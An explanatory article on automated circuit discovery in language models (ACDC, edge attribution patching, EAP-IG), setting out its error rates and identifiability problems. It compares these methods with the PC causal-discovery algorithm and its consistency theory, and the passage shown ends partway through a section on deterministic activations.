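# Error control and identifiability in automated circuit discovery

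## What automated circuit discovery does and how its answers can be wrong

Automated circuit discovery methods search a trained neural network, usually a language model, for the small set of internal connections responsible for one narrow behaviour, such as completing a date correctly. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network computes by examining its internal parts. The result is a circuit, a subgraph of the model's computation graph that is claimed to produce the behaviour.

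Researchers first found circuits by hand, testing one component after another. Automated methods instead make tens of thousands of keep-or-remove decisions per run. Each decision can wrongly keep a connection that does not belong or remove one that does. Several different circuits may also answer the question equally well, in which case reporting only one is misleading even if every decision was sound. Statisticians have studied these problems for decades as multiple testing and identifiability. Circuit research has mostly not drawn on that work. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that circuit researchers seldom even report uncertainty estimates.

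### A transformer as a graph

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position. Each component takes its input from a shared running sum, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. A component's input is therefore the sum of the outputs of everything upstream, and it can be split into those terms. Each term is an edge, a connection that carries one component's output to another.

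GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A head has three separate inputs (the query and key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it moves), and each upstream component has a separate edge to each input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges, counted this way. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports 32,923. The difference of 432 is three per head, the number added by also counting the links from each head's own query, key and value to the head. Both totals are valid, but the share of edges that a method got wrong depends on which one is the denominator. Larger models have around a million edges, according to *Data-driven Circuit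 Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026).

### Clean prompts, corrupted prompts and patching

A standard test case comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. They scored the model by the probability difference, which is the total probability of the years after the start year minus that of the start year and those before it. The score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averages 0.817 over 10,000 such prompts.

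Each clean prompt has a corrupted version that replaces the last two digits of the start year with "01", for example changing "1732" to "1701". Almost any ending year is valid after "1701", so a component that normally favours years above 32 now favours years above 1, and the model makes more mistakes.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every component's output, then runs it on the clean prompt with one stored output swapped in. When the swap is limited to a single edge, such as the one from head 1 of layer 9 to the MLP of layer 9, that MLP receives the head's "1701" output while every other component still receives the "1732" output directly. The resulting change in the score is the effect of that edge on that pair of prompts. The edge effect is the average of this change over a stated distribution of prompt pairs.

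Patching can detect an edge only if the edge's value differs between the two prompts. Both prompts say that a war lasted from one year to another, so an edge that transmits only this fact carries the same value in both runs, and swapping it changes nothing. Its measured effect is exactly zero, even though the model may need it. The circuit that the search finds therefore depends on the choice of corrupted prompt.

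So is the choice of metric. Besides the probability difference, two others are common. The logit difference subtracts the model's raw score (logit) for a wrong answer from its raw score for the right one. It is the usual metric for indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which Mary and John go to the store, "John gave a bottle of milk to" follows, and the model should answer "Mary". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole probability distributions:

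D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where P is the full model's distribution over next tokens, Q is the patched model's, and the sum runs over all tokens y. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Conmy and colleagues prefer it because it needs no list of right and wrong answers and because a subgraph cannot beat the full model on it. With the logit difference a subgraph can, and in one run of an early version of their algorithm the value swung between 1.5 and 5.0 as edges disappeared.

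### ACDC, line by line

Conmy and colleagues introduced Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) in 2023, and it gave automated search over edges in language models its present form. Its inputs are the computation graph G, a set of paired clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ.

1. Set the working subgraph H equal to the full graph G.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
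3. Take the next node v and go through the edges that feed it, one at a time.
4. For an edge from w to v, form H_new, which is H without that edge. Running H_new on a clean prompt means giving every absent edge its value from the corrupted prompt.
5. Compute D_KL(G‖H_new) − D_KL(G‖H), averaged over the prompts. This is how much further the predictions drift from the full model's when the edge goes.
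6. If the rise is less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
7. When every node has had its turn, return H.

Suppose τ is 0.010 and the working subgraph has a divergence of 0.050. Patching out an edge raises it to 0.056. The rise of 0.006 is below the threshold, so ACDC removes the edge, and 0.056 becomes the new baseline. If patching out the next edge raises the divergence to 0.063, ACDC removes that edge too, although the two removals together add 0.013, which is more than τ. The threshold limits the increase at each step but does very little to limit the total, since there are some 32,000 steps. After its first deletion, ACDC measures each edge's effect given everything it has already deleted, rather than its effect in the intact model, so the order of removal can matter.

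On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small, using 100 prompts, probability difference as the metric, and a threshold τ of 0.01585. On the IOI task, using KL divergence and a τ of 0.00398, it kept 443 edges. These counts depend directly on τ, and a researcher can get a smaller circuit by raising it.

The circuits found by hand are larger. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained IOI in GPT-2 small with 26 attention heads in seven classes. Conmy and colleagues wrote that explanation out as a list of 1,041 edges, and the hand-found Greater-Than circuit as a list of 262. These counts are high partly because the team connected every member of one group of components to every member of the next wherever the original diagram had a single arrow.

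### Scoring all edges at once

ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoids this by estimating all the effects together. For an edge from u to v the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL,

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss (usually the task metric with its sign reversed) with respect to the input of v. This is a first-order Taylor approximation: it takes the slope of the loss at the clean value and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the corrupted value. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield every score. One then averages over prompts, sorts by absolute value and keeps the top k edges.

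The approximation fails where the slope changes between the clean and corrupted values. If the loss is flat at the clean value, EAP gives the edge a score near zero even when replacing the whole value would raise the loss a lot. KL divergence is the extreme case, because it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed. Its gradient there is zero, so plain EAP cannot use it. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which blends the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions and averages the gradient over the blends. They found that five steps were enough, so the method takes a few times as much compute as EAP. They also replaced the plain top-k cut with a greedy procedure for assembling edges into a circuit, because the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better.

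Both methods score each edge as if it were the only one removed from the model. ACDC tests each edge in a graph from which many others have already been removed, so its result for an edge can differ from theirs without either being wrong.

By 2026 the gradient methods had become the usual choice. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) offers thirteen discovery algorithms in one software library and recommends EAP-IG as the default. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG also has the best average score on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. Newer variants change part of this framework. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient step with a different attribution rule, RelP, and gets the best score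 on three of five benchmark tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well in a 2025 competition on MIB.

Researchers still use ACDC when they want real interventions and have the compute to run them. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to extract 75 circuits from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten per circuit. It is also possible to patch each edge of GPT-2 small separately and exactly, but a hundred prompts would take about 6.5 million forward passes, based on Méloux and colleagues' formula of two passes per edge and prompt.

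*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes two other lines of work that developed alongside these. Mask-based methods such as Edge Pruning use gradient descent to learn which edges the model does not need. Circuit Tracer replaces the MLPs with a more readable approximation built from sparse features, then draws a graph of the features active on a single prompt. An edge in such a graph represents one feature's direct influence on another, so error rates for edges between heads and MLPs do not apply to it.

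### What makes an edge spurious

An edge is spurious if the method reports it but it does not meet the definition of belonging to the circuit, and missing if it meets the definition but the method leaves it out. Both terms are meaningful only once that definition is stated, but papers on circuit discovery often leave it implicit.

One candidate is the population quantity that Méloux and colleagues write down. Let S(e, x, x′) be the effect of patching edge e on clean prompt x with values from corrupted prompt x′. The target is its expectation over the distribution D of prompt pairs,

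μₑ = E[ S(e, x, x′) ], with (x, x′) drawn from D,

and the average over the prompts at hand is an estimate of it. That settles what the researcher is estimating, but it does not yet say which edges belong. If every edge with μₑ ≠ 0 belongs, then hardly any edge is spurious, because almost any patch in a trained network shifts the output by some tiny amount. Requiring |μₑ| to exceed a stated minimum is more sensible, though someone has to choose and defend the minimum. Even then, an edge that raises the score on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half has an average effect of zero and drops out.

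The choice of definition matters more when edges are redundant. Suppose two edges both carry the start year to the late MLPs, and either is enough. Patching either one alone has an effect near zero. ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first, which makes the other essential, so it keeps that one. The remaining edge is spurious under the average-effect definition but correct under ACDC's own criterion.

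Judging a discovered circuit also requires deciding whether harmful edges belong in it. The IOI circuit includes "negative" heads that push the model away from the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with the logit difference as the metric, it never recovered these heads, because deleting them improves the score. Whether their edges count as missing depends on whether the circuit is supposed to contain everything that affects the behaviour or only what supports it.

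How many errors ACDC made on the Greater-Than task depends on whether the hand-found circuit is correct. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belong to the 262-edge circuit found by hand. If that circuit is the truth, ACDC reported no spurious edges and missed 194 real ones, about three quarters of the total. Conmy and colleagues warn against taking the hand-found circuits so literally, because they expect these circuits to contain superfluous edges and lack important ones. ACDC may therefore have been right to remove some of the 194 edges.

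### The statistical vocabulary

Once a definition is in place, testing starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the data may contradict. For an edge, the natural null is that its average effect is zero, or is smaller than the stated minimum. These examples use invented numbers and take zero effect as the null.

| Term | Meaning | Example with edges |
|---|---|---|
| p-value | The probability of data at least as extreme as the actual data, if the null hypothesis is true | Patching an edge lowers the score by 0.010 on average, with a standard error of 0.005. With a true effect of zero, a mean this far from zero turns up about one time in twenty, so p is about 0.05. |
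| Type I error | Rejecting a null hypothesis that is true | The method reports an edge whose true effect is zero: a spurious edge. |
| Type II error | Failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false | The method omits an edge with a real effect because the sample of prompts was too small: a missing edge. |
| Family-wise error rate | The probability of reporting even one spurious edge | Five in every hundred repetitions of the whole search return a circuit with at least one spurious edge: the rate is 5%. |
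| False discovery rate (FDR) | The expected share of spurious edges among the edges reported | At an FDR of 10%, a search that reports 68 edges each time includes about seven spurious ones on average. |
| Power | The probability of detecting a real edge of a given strength | The search reports an edge with a true effect of 0.02 in 80 of 100 fresh samples of prompts: its power at that strength is 80%. |
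| Identifiability | The property that unlimited data of the stated kind would single out one answer | Two edges carry the same information and either is enough. No number of further prompts settles which of them is "the" circuit. |

ACDC and EAP in their original form compute none of these. ACDC compares a sample average with a fixed threshold, so it treats an edge whose removal worsens the score by 0.02 on every prompt the same as one whose effect varies widely around an average of 0.02. EAP returns k edges whether or not the model has any mechanism for the task, and users can choose k on any basis. For example, *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which runs ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG on one small network, has the gradient methods keep as many connections as ACDC kept, between three and ten. The threshold and k control the size of a circuit, but neither gives an error rate.

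When circuit researchers use statistical tests, they usually apply them after a circuit has been extracted. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits extracted from different kinds of input and tested whether each circuit worked best on the kind it came from. They report that for their main task the comparison has 80% power only for accuracy advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. In a second task they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard procedure for limiting the FDR, to five such comparisons, one per model. They selected the edges in the circuits using ACDC's threshold, without a statistical test.

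### Four ways for a finding to fail

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis detected apparent responses in parts of its brain because the researchers had tested many small volumes of tissue without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that AI research can make similar mistakes, since several methods yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. A simple statistical correction would have prevented the salmon error, but the paper argues that interpretability has harder problems, and it separates four ways in which a finding can fail.

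Its framework describes any explanation by three choices: the questions about the model that the explanation should answer, the class of explanations allowed, and a measure of how wrong an answer is. In circuit discovery, a typical question is "what does the model output when everything outside this subgraph is patched?", the class is the set of subgraphs, and the measure is often KL divergence. The risk of a circuit is its expected error over those questions.

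Estimation error is the difference between the result from a finite sample and the result from unlimited data. With a different hundred Greater-Than prompts, some edges would rise above ACDC's threshold and others would fall below it. Variation between random seeds and settings also counts as estimation error, as does failing to correct for multiple tests. More prompts and better statistics, such as controlling the false discovery rate, help reduce this error.

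Misspecification means that even the best explanation in the allowed class fits poorly, so the lowest achievable risk is high. This can happen when the class lacks a distinction needed to describe the model. For example, in a small model that completes Python documentation, one attention head does different jobs at two token positions. Conmy and colleagues searched a graph without separate nodes for positions, and they acknowledge that no circuit in that graph can tell the two jobs apart.

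Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations reach the same lowest risk. The pair of redundant edges is a small example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the deepest of the four problems, because redundancy is widespread in neural networks and better uncertainty estimates do not remove the ambiguity. Researchers can ask richer questions, using interventions designed to separate the candidates, or they can report the whole equivalence class, meaning all the circuits that fit the evidence equally well. Error rates for single edges are hard to define here, because an edge that appears in half of the equally good circuits is neither clearly real nor clearly spurious.

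The last failure is a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed. Bayat Makou and colleagues document a mismatch that is common in circuit work. A method selects particular edges, but the evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The score is therefore for a much larger subgraph than the one reported, and in their experiments it overstated the circuit's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

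Readers make the same mistake with EAP when they take its scores for measured effects. Syed and colleagues compared the two on the Python task and found that the scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). Using more prompts would estimate the average gradient more precisely, but would not bring it closer to the effect of patching the edge.

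## The PC algorithm and the conditions under which it finds the right graph

Causal discovery is the statistical problem of working out from data which variables influence which. One of its standard methods, the PC algorithm, starts from a graph with every possible edge and deletes edges one at a time, much as ACDC does. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced it in 1991, and it is named after their first names. Statisticians have since proved that it finds the right graph under certain conditions and estimated how often those conditions fail.

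### Causal graphs and conditional independence

In a causal graph each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. The graphs here are directed and acyclic, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A middle variable can link two others in three ways:

- **Chain:** rainfall → soil moisture → plant growth. Fields with more rain have more growth. Among fields with equal moisture, however, rainfall gives no further information about growth. The two are dependent, but independent given moisture.
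- **Fork:** plant growth ← soil moisture → mosquito numbers. The pattern is the same: growth and mosquitoes are dependent, but independent given moisture.
- **Collider:** rainfall → soil moisture ← irrigation. If the sprinklers run on a fixed timetable, rainfall and irrigation are independent. Among equally moist fields, though, one that had little rain probably had more irrigation. The two become dependent given moisture.

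The general rule is called d-separation. A set S of variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendant in S. Two variables are d-separated given S if S blocks every path between them.

Inferring a graph from test results requires several assumptions, which Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) set out in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*. Under the causal Markov condition, d-separated variables are independent. Causal faithfulness, the converse, means that every independence in the data follows from a d-separation in the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. (It is unrelated to circuit faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces its model's output.) Causal sufficiency means that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. The last assumption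 is that the test results are correct.

Under these assumptions, an edge joins two variables exactly when they are dependent given every subset of the other variables, as Kalisch and Bühlmann (2007) explain in *Estimating High-Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs with the PC-Algorithm*. Finding one subset that makes them independent therefore rules out the edge.

### The algorithm on four variables

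Suppose rainfall and irrigation both raise soil moisture, and moisture raises growth. The PC algorithm has measurements of all four variables but not the graph. Zhang and Spirtes (2003) use a graph of this shape as their main example in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*.

With p variables, trying every conditioning set would take 2^(p−2) tests per pair, or about 268 million when p is 30. The PC algorithm avoids most of these tests by starting with small sets and conditioning only on current neighbours of one of the two variables. These sets are enough if every test is correct. When two variables have no edge between them in the true graph, conditioning on the direct causes of one of them separates the pair, and the algorithm never deletes the edges to those causes.

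The search begins with all six edges.

| Size of conditioning set | What the tests find | Edges left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rainfall and irrigation are independent. All other pairs are dependent. | 5 |
| 1 | Rainfall and growth are independent given moisture. So are irrigation and growth. | 3 |
| 2 | Moisture still depends on each of the other three variables, given the remaining two. | 3 |

No variable has enough neighbours for a conditioning set of size three, so the algorithm stops deleting edges. The remaining edges form the skeleton, which is the graph without arrowheads. They connect moisture to each of the other three variables.

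The algorithm then directs the remaining edges. To do this, it uses the sets it stored when it deleted edges, each of which made a pair of variables independent. Rainfall and irrigation share the neighbour moisture, but the set that separated them was empty. Because moisture was not in that set, it must be a collider, and the algorithm draws rainfall → moisture ← irrigation. A collider whose two causes have no edge between them is called a v-structure. Moisture did separate rainfall from growth, so it cannot be a collider on that path, and the last edge must run from moisture to growth. The algorithm has now recovered the whole graph.

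With real data, each independence decision is a statistical test. For Gaussian variables, two variables are independent given S exactly when their partial correlation is zero. This is the correlation that remains after subtracting what S predicts about each of them. The test transforms the sample partial correlation r into

z = ½ · log( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

and rejects independence if √(n − |S| − 3) · |z| exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2). Here n is the number of samples, |S| is the size of the conditioning set, α is the significance level and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the test does not reject, the algorithm deletes the edge.

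### Why the output is a class of graphs

Including the irrigation variable made the directions recoverable. With only rainfall, moisture and growth, the tests would find only that rainfall and growth are independent given moisture. Three graphs fit this result equally well, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish them: a chain from rainfall to growth, a chain from growth to rainfall, and a fork with moisture as the common cause.

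Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Two graphs belong to the same class if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The PC algorithm returns one partly directed graph for the whole class, with an arrow where an edge has the same direction in every member and an undirected edge where the direction varies.

Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating High-Dimensional Intervention Effects from Observational Data*, give an example with three undirected edges. Of the eight ways to direct them, four would create v-structures that conflict with the data, which leaves four possible graphs. To estimate how strongly one variable affects an outcome, they compute the effect separately for each graph. This gives up to three different answers here, because the variables to adjust for differ between graphs. They use the smallest absolute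 value as a lower bound on the size of the effect, which lets them draw a conclusion without picking one graph.

### The consistency theorem

A method is consistent if its probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows. Kalisch and Bühlmann proved this for the PC algorithm even when there are many more variables than samples. They let the number of variables pₙ and the graph itself change with the sample size n, under four conditions:

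1. The data are Gaussian and causally faithful to the graph.
2. The number of variables grows no faster than some power of n: pₙ = O(nᵃ) for a finite a.
3. The graph is sparse. The largest number of neighbours of any variable is O(n^(1−b)), with 0 < b ≤ 1.
4. Every nonzero partial correlation has an absolute value of at least cₙ, where 1/cₙ = O(n^d) and 0 < d < b/2. All of them also stay below some fixed M < 1.

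Then there is a sequence of significance levels αₙ, shrinking to zero, for which

P(estimated skeleton = true skeleton) = 1 − O( exp(−C · n^(1−2d)) )

for some constant C > 0. The same bound holds for the equivalence class, because the directions follow mechanically once every test is correct.

Kalisch and Bühlmann prove this by adding up the error probabilities of all the tests the algorithm might run. If the conditioning sets have at most m variables, there are on the order of p^(m+2) such tests. The probability that a single test is wrong falls roughly as exp(−C·n·cₙ²), which outweighs the growth in the number of tests. Condition 4 is essential because if some partial correlations were nonzero but arbitrarily small, no sample size would make every test reliable.

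One suitable significance level is

αₙ = 2 · (1 − Φ(√n · cₙ / 2)).

The significance level places the cut-off halfway between zero and the weakest permitted correlation. If that correlation is 0.1, the level at n = 1,000 samples is about 0.11, so a test would wrongly reject independence about 11% of the time. It would miss a correlation of 0.1 about 6% of the time, and a search with thousands of such tests would almost certainly make mistakes. At n = 10,000, the level is about 6 in 10 million, and both error rates are below one in a million.

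In practice cₙ is unknown, so nobody can compute this level. The constant C is also unspecified, and Kalisch and Bühlmann describe their explicit error bound as loose. The theorem guarantees that errors eventually vanish, but it does not give an error rate for a particular dataset.

Kalisch and Bühlmann therefore used simulations to look for a good significance level. They tried eight levels from 0.00005 to 0.1 on 70 combinations of graph size, sample size and density. They counted how many edges they would have to add, remove or reverse to correct each result. Levels of 0.005 and 0.01 did best on average.

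### Error rates in simulations

In another simulation, Kalisch and Bühlmann increased the number of variables much faster than the number of samples, while keeping α fixed at 0.05. The true positive rate is the share of real edges that the algorithm found, and the false positive rate is the share of absent edges that it reported as present. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Variables | Samples | Average neighbours | True positive rate | False positive rate | Approximate share of reported edges that are spurious |
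|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 0.023 | 15% |
| 27 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.011 | 16% |
| 81 | 150 | 2.4 | 0.753 | 0.0065 | 22% |
| 243 | 200 | 2.8 | 0.774 | 0.0040 | 31% |
| 729 | 250 | 3.2 | 0.794 | 0.0022 | 39% |
| 2,187 | 300 | 3.5 | 0.805 | 0.0012 | 48% |

Both rates improve from row to row, and Kalisch and Bühlmann take this as confirmation of their theory. But the share of reported edges that are spurious rises. With 2,187 variables there are about 2.4 million absent edges, so a false positive rate of 0.12% yields roughly 2,900 spurious edges, alongside about 3,100 real ones. The theorem allows α to shrink as n grows, but Kalisch and Bühlmann kept it fixed in this simulation.

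The false positive rates are far below α because an edge survives only if every one of its tests rejects independence. Each test is therefore another chance to delete the edge, even if the edge is real. If a real edge faced ten independent tests, each with 90% power, it would survive only about 35% of the time. The tests in a PC search are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration, but additional tests still make a real edge less likely to survive.

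Power also falls as conditioning sets grow. With 50 samples and a 5% significance level, a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 to count as nonzero when the conditioning set is empty, and about 0.36 when the set contains 20 variables.

Averin and colleagues point out that most implementations do not correct for the number of tests and treat α as a tuning parameter, although some versions of the algorithm control the false discovery rate.

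### How one missing edge produces a spurious one

Errors can also cause further errors. Suppose the irrigation water in the earlier example is slightly salty, so that it harms growth directly while helping it through moisture. The true graph now has a fourth edge, irrigation → growth. Suppose also that the two effects are exactly equal in size:

moisture = rainfall + irrigation + noise

growth = moisture − irrigation + noise

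Let rainfall, irrigation and both noise terms be independent, each with variance 1. Irrigation cancels out of the second equation, so it is uncorrelated with growth, and the algorithm deletes the edge between them in the first stage.

Rainfall affects growth only through moisture, so the two variables should have no edge between them. Separating them requires conditioning on both moisture and irrigation. Conditioning on moisture alone does not work, because moisture is a collider between rainfall and irrigation. The algorithm never tests the right set, because it conditions only on current neighbours of rainfall or growth, and irrigation is no longer a neighbour of either. Given moisture alone, rainfall and growth have a partial correlation of about 0.32, so the spurious edge stays.

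The algorithm also gets edge directions wrong. Irrigation and growth looked independent with an empty conditioning set, so the algorithm treats moisture as a collider between them and draws an arrow from growth to moisture. Even with unlimited data, one cancellation has caused a missing edge, a spurious edge and a reversed arrow.

### Pointwise and uniform consistency

Causal faithfulness rules out exact cancellations like this one. The usual defence is that an exact cancellation has probability zero if effect strengths vary continuously. Near-cancellations are more common, and they cause the same trouble in a finite sample. If irrigation's direct effect were −0.99 instead of −1, its correlation with growth would be about 0.006. The data would be causally faithful to the graph, but it would take more than 100,000 samples to have a 50% chance of detecting that correlation at the 5% level.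 With a direct effect of −0.999, it would take more than ten million.

A method is pointwise consistent if, for each fixed distribution, its probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows. The sample size needed may depend on the distribution, which is unknown. A method is uniformly consistent if its worst-case probability of error over all allowed distributions goes to zero as the sample grows. A researcher can in principle choose a large enough sample size in advance, without knowing the true distribution, only if the method is uniformly consistent.

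Zhang and Spirtes start from a result by James Robins and colleagues that, when the time order of the variables is unknown, the causal Markov and causal faithfulness assumptions allow pointwise but not uniform consistency. For any distribution in which a causal effect has a given nonzero value, there is another arbitrarily close to it in which the effect is clearly different, so no fixed sample size is enough to tell all such pairs apart.

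Zhang and Spirtes therefore propose a stronger assumption. A Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. Under this assumption, for any fixed λ above zero, algorithms like PC are uniformly consistent without modification. Kalisch and Bühlmann's fourth condition is similar, except that their threshold may shrink as the sample grows.

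Strong faithfulness also rules out weak edges, which may be unrealistic. Zhang and Spirtes consider a milder assumption that allows weak edges but requires the direct effect between two variables to be small whenever a partial correlation between them is small. Uniform consistency is still possible under this assumption, but only for methods that can return "no conclusion" in some cases.

### How often strong faithfulness fails

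In *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) measured how restrictive strong faithfulness is. They generated random ten-variable graphs in which each variable had two neighbours on average, and drew the strength of every edge uniformly between −1 and 1. Nearly all the resulting distributions violated strong faithfulness at λ = 0.1, about 90% at λ = 0.01 and about 70% at λ = 0.001.

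The theory for the PC algorithm requires λ to be of the order of √(q · log p / n), where q is the largest number of neighbours. With ten variables, at most four neighbours and a proportionality constant of one, λ is 0.1 for about 1,000 samples, 0.01 for about 100,000 and 0.001 for about ten million. So even with ten million samples, the guarantee would not cover most of these small, sparse graphs.

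The shape of the graph matters as well. Uhler and colleagues derived lower bounds on the share of violations for three kinds of graph. For ten variables and λ = 0.01, their formulas give:

| Shape of the graph | Lower bound on the share of violations |
|---|---|
| Tree (only one route between any two variables) | 9% |
| Single loop, ignoring the direction of the arrows | 37% |
| Two variables joined by eight parallel routes | over 99.9% |

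Requiring all edges to be strong helps a great deal in a tree, where effects cannot cancel and violations come only from weak edges. It makes hardly any difference in a graph with many parallel routes, because strong effects can cancel too.

Uhler and colleagues conclude that consistency with many more variables than samples is "rather unrealistic". Even for trees, the number of variables must be small compared with √(n / log n), which is about 270 for a million samples. This suggests that the fourth condition of Kalisch and Bühlmann's theorem rarely holds in large graphs, but it does not contradict the theorem.

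The strongest reason to doubt these percentages is the assumption that edge strengths are uniformly distributed. Uhler and colleagues acknowledge that violations would be less common if more edges were strong and more common if more were weak. The PC algorithm also needs only the partial correlations that its tests rely on to be large. When Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with a weaker condition that covers only real edges and limited conditioning sets, the share of violations fell only slightly.

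Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the causal order. Uhler and colleagues note that if the order is known, the graph can be found by checking whether each possible edge has a coefficient of zero, given the other variables earlier in that order. Cancellation between routes is then no longer a problem. In the salty-water example, irrigation's direct effect on growth is clear once rainfall and moisture are held fixed.

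### Order dependence and PC-stable

The original PC algorithm can return different graphs for the same data if the variables are reordered. It updates its lists of neighbours after every edge deletion, so an early deletion changes which conditioning sets are available to later tests. The order would not matter if every test were correct, but when some are wrong, it determines which errors spread. According to *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016), the effect is minor with few variables, while *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) reports that it can be very severe with many variables and few samples.

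Colombo and Maathuis (2012) proposed a remedy, PC-stable, in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*. It freezes every variable's list of neighbours at the start of each stage, so the skeleton no longer depends on the order of the variables. For example, all tests with conditioning sets of size one use the same lists, and deletions made during those tests affect the choice of conditioning sets only from size two onwards. In one of the paper's examples, the data suggest two deletions at the same stage, correct or not, and PC-stable makes both regardless of which it considers first.

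The stable version runs more tests because the lists are not shortened until a stage ends. However, the tests within a stage can run in parallel. All six libraries that Averin and colleagues compared offer the stable version.

Freezing the lists does not settle the directions of the arrows. Maathuis and colleagues describe samples in which one set of tests implies an arrow from A to B and another implies the reverse. The usual implementation keeps whichever arrow it drew last. Samples can also produce a partly directed graph that matches no causal graph. Colombo and Maathuis therefore also proposed a majority rule, which treats the shared neighbour of two variables as a collider only if it appears in fewer than half of the sets that separate them. This makes the decisions about colliders independent of the order too.

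Neither change makes the individual tests more accurate. In the salty-water example, PC-stable would return the same wrong skeleton for every ordering of the variables.

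## Whether those guarantees carry over to circuits

Yin, Wei and colleagues point out in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) that ACDC's edge-by-edge pruning resembles the PC algorithm. However, the two methods are used to answer different questions.

| | PC algorithm | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting graph | An edge between every pair of variables, with unknown directions | The model's own computation graph, with known directions |
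| What it tests | Whether two variables are independent, given a set of others | Whether patching an edge moves the output further from the full model's, given the edges already removed |
| Threshold | α, the chance that a single test wrongly rejects independence | τ, the largest rise in divergence allowed for one deletion |
| Meaning of a deletion | Neither variable directly causes the other | The behaviour survives without the edge, which still exists in the model |
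| Assumptions | Causal Markov condition, causal faithfulness, causal sufficiency, correct tests | None stated formally. In effect, that the prompts isolate one behaviour and that testing edges one at a time is enough |
| What is proved | The chance of returning the wrong equivalence class goes to zero as the sample grows, if the graph is sparse and no dependence is too weak | Only a limit on the total divergence, derived below |

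The consistency theorems for PC do not apply to ACDC, because ACDC does not test for independence. Conmy and colleagues evaluated ACDC by experiment and proved nothing about which edges it recovers. The claim that ACDC finds the right edges because PC does therefore rests only on an analogy.

The thresholds also respond differently to more data. With α fixed, a larger sample lets PC detect weaker dependencies, so it keeps more edges. More prompts make ACDC's estimates more precise but don't change its cut-off, τ.

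### What makes circuits easier

PC has to infer which edges exist and which way they point. In a transformer, researchers know both from the architecture and want to find which of the existing edges matter for a behaviour.

Researchers can also set any internal value directly. In observational data, two variables may be correlated only because they share an unmeasured cause. Patching avoids this problem because if replacing one edge's value changes the output, that edge affected the output. Because runs are repeatable, a researcher can also run the same prompt with and without a patch and attribute the whole difference to the patch, which isn't possible in a field study of rainfall and plant growth.

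### What makes them harder

A network's activations are deterministic. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalises a network as a causal model in which each internal variable is a fixed function of its parents and the input. Suppose head A feeds head B. Once the prompt is fixed, both outputs are constants, so they are independent of each other. A PC search that could condition on the prompt would delete the edge from A to B, even though it exists. This independence violates causal faithfulness exactly, without any effects having to cancel.

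The residual stream causes a similar problem. If a component's input is the sum s = a + b + c, then s does not vary once a, b and c are fixed, so its partial correlation with any other variable is zero divided by zero.

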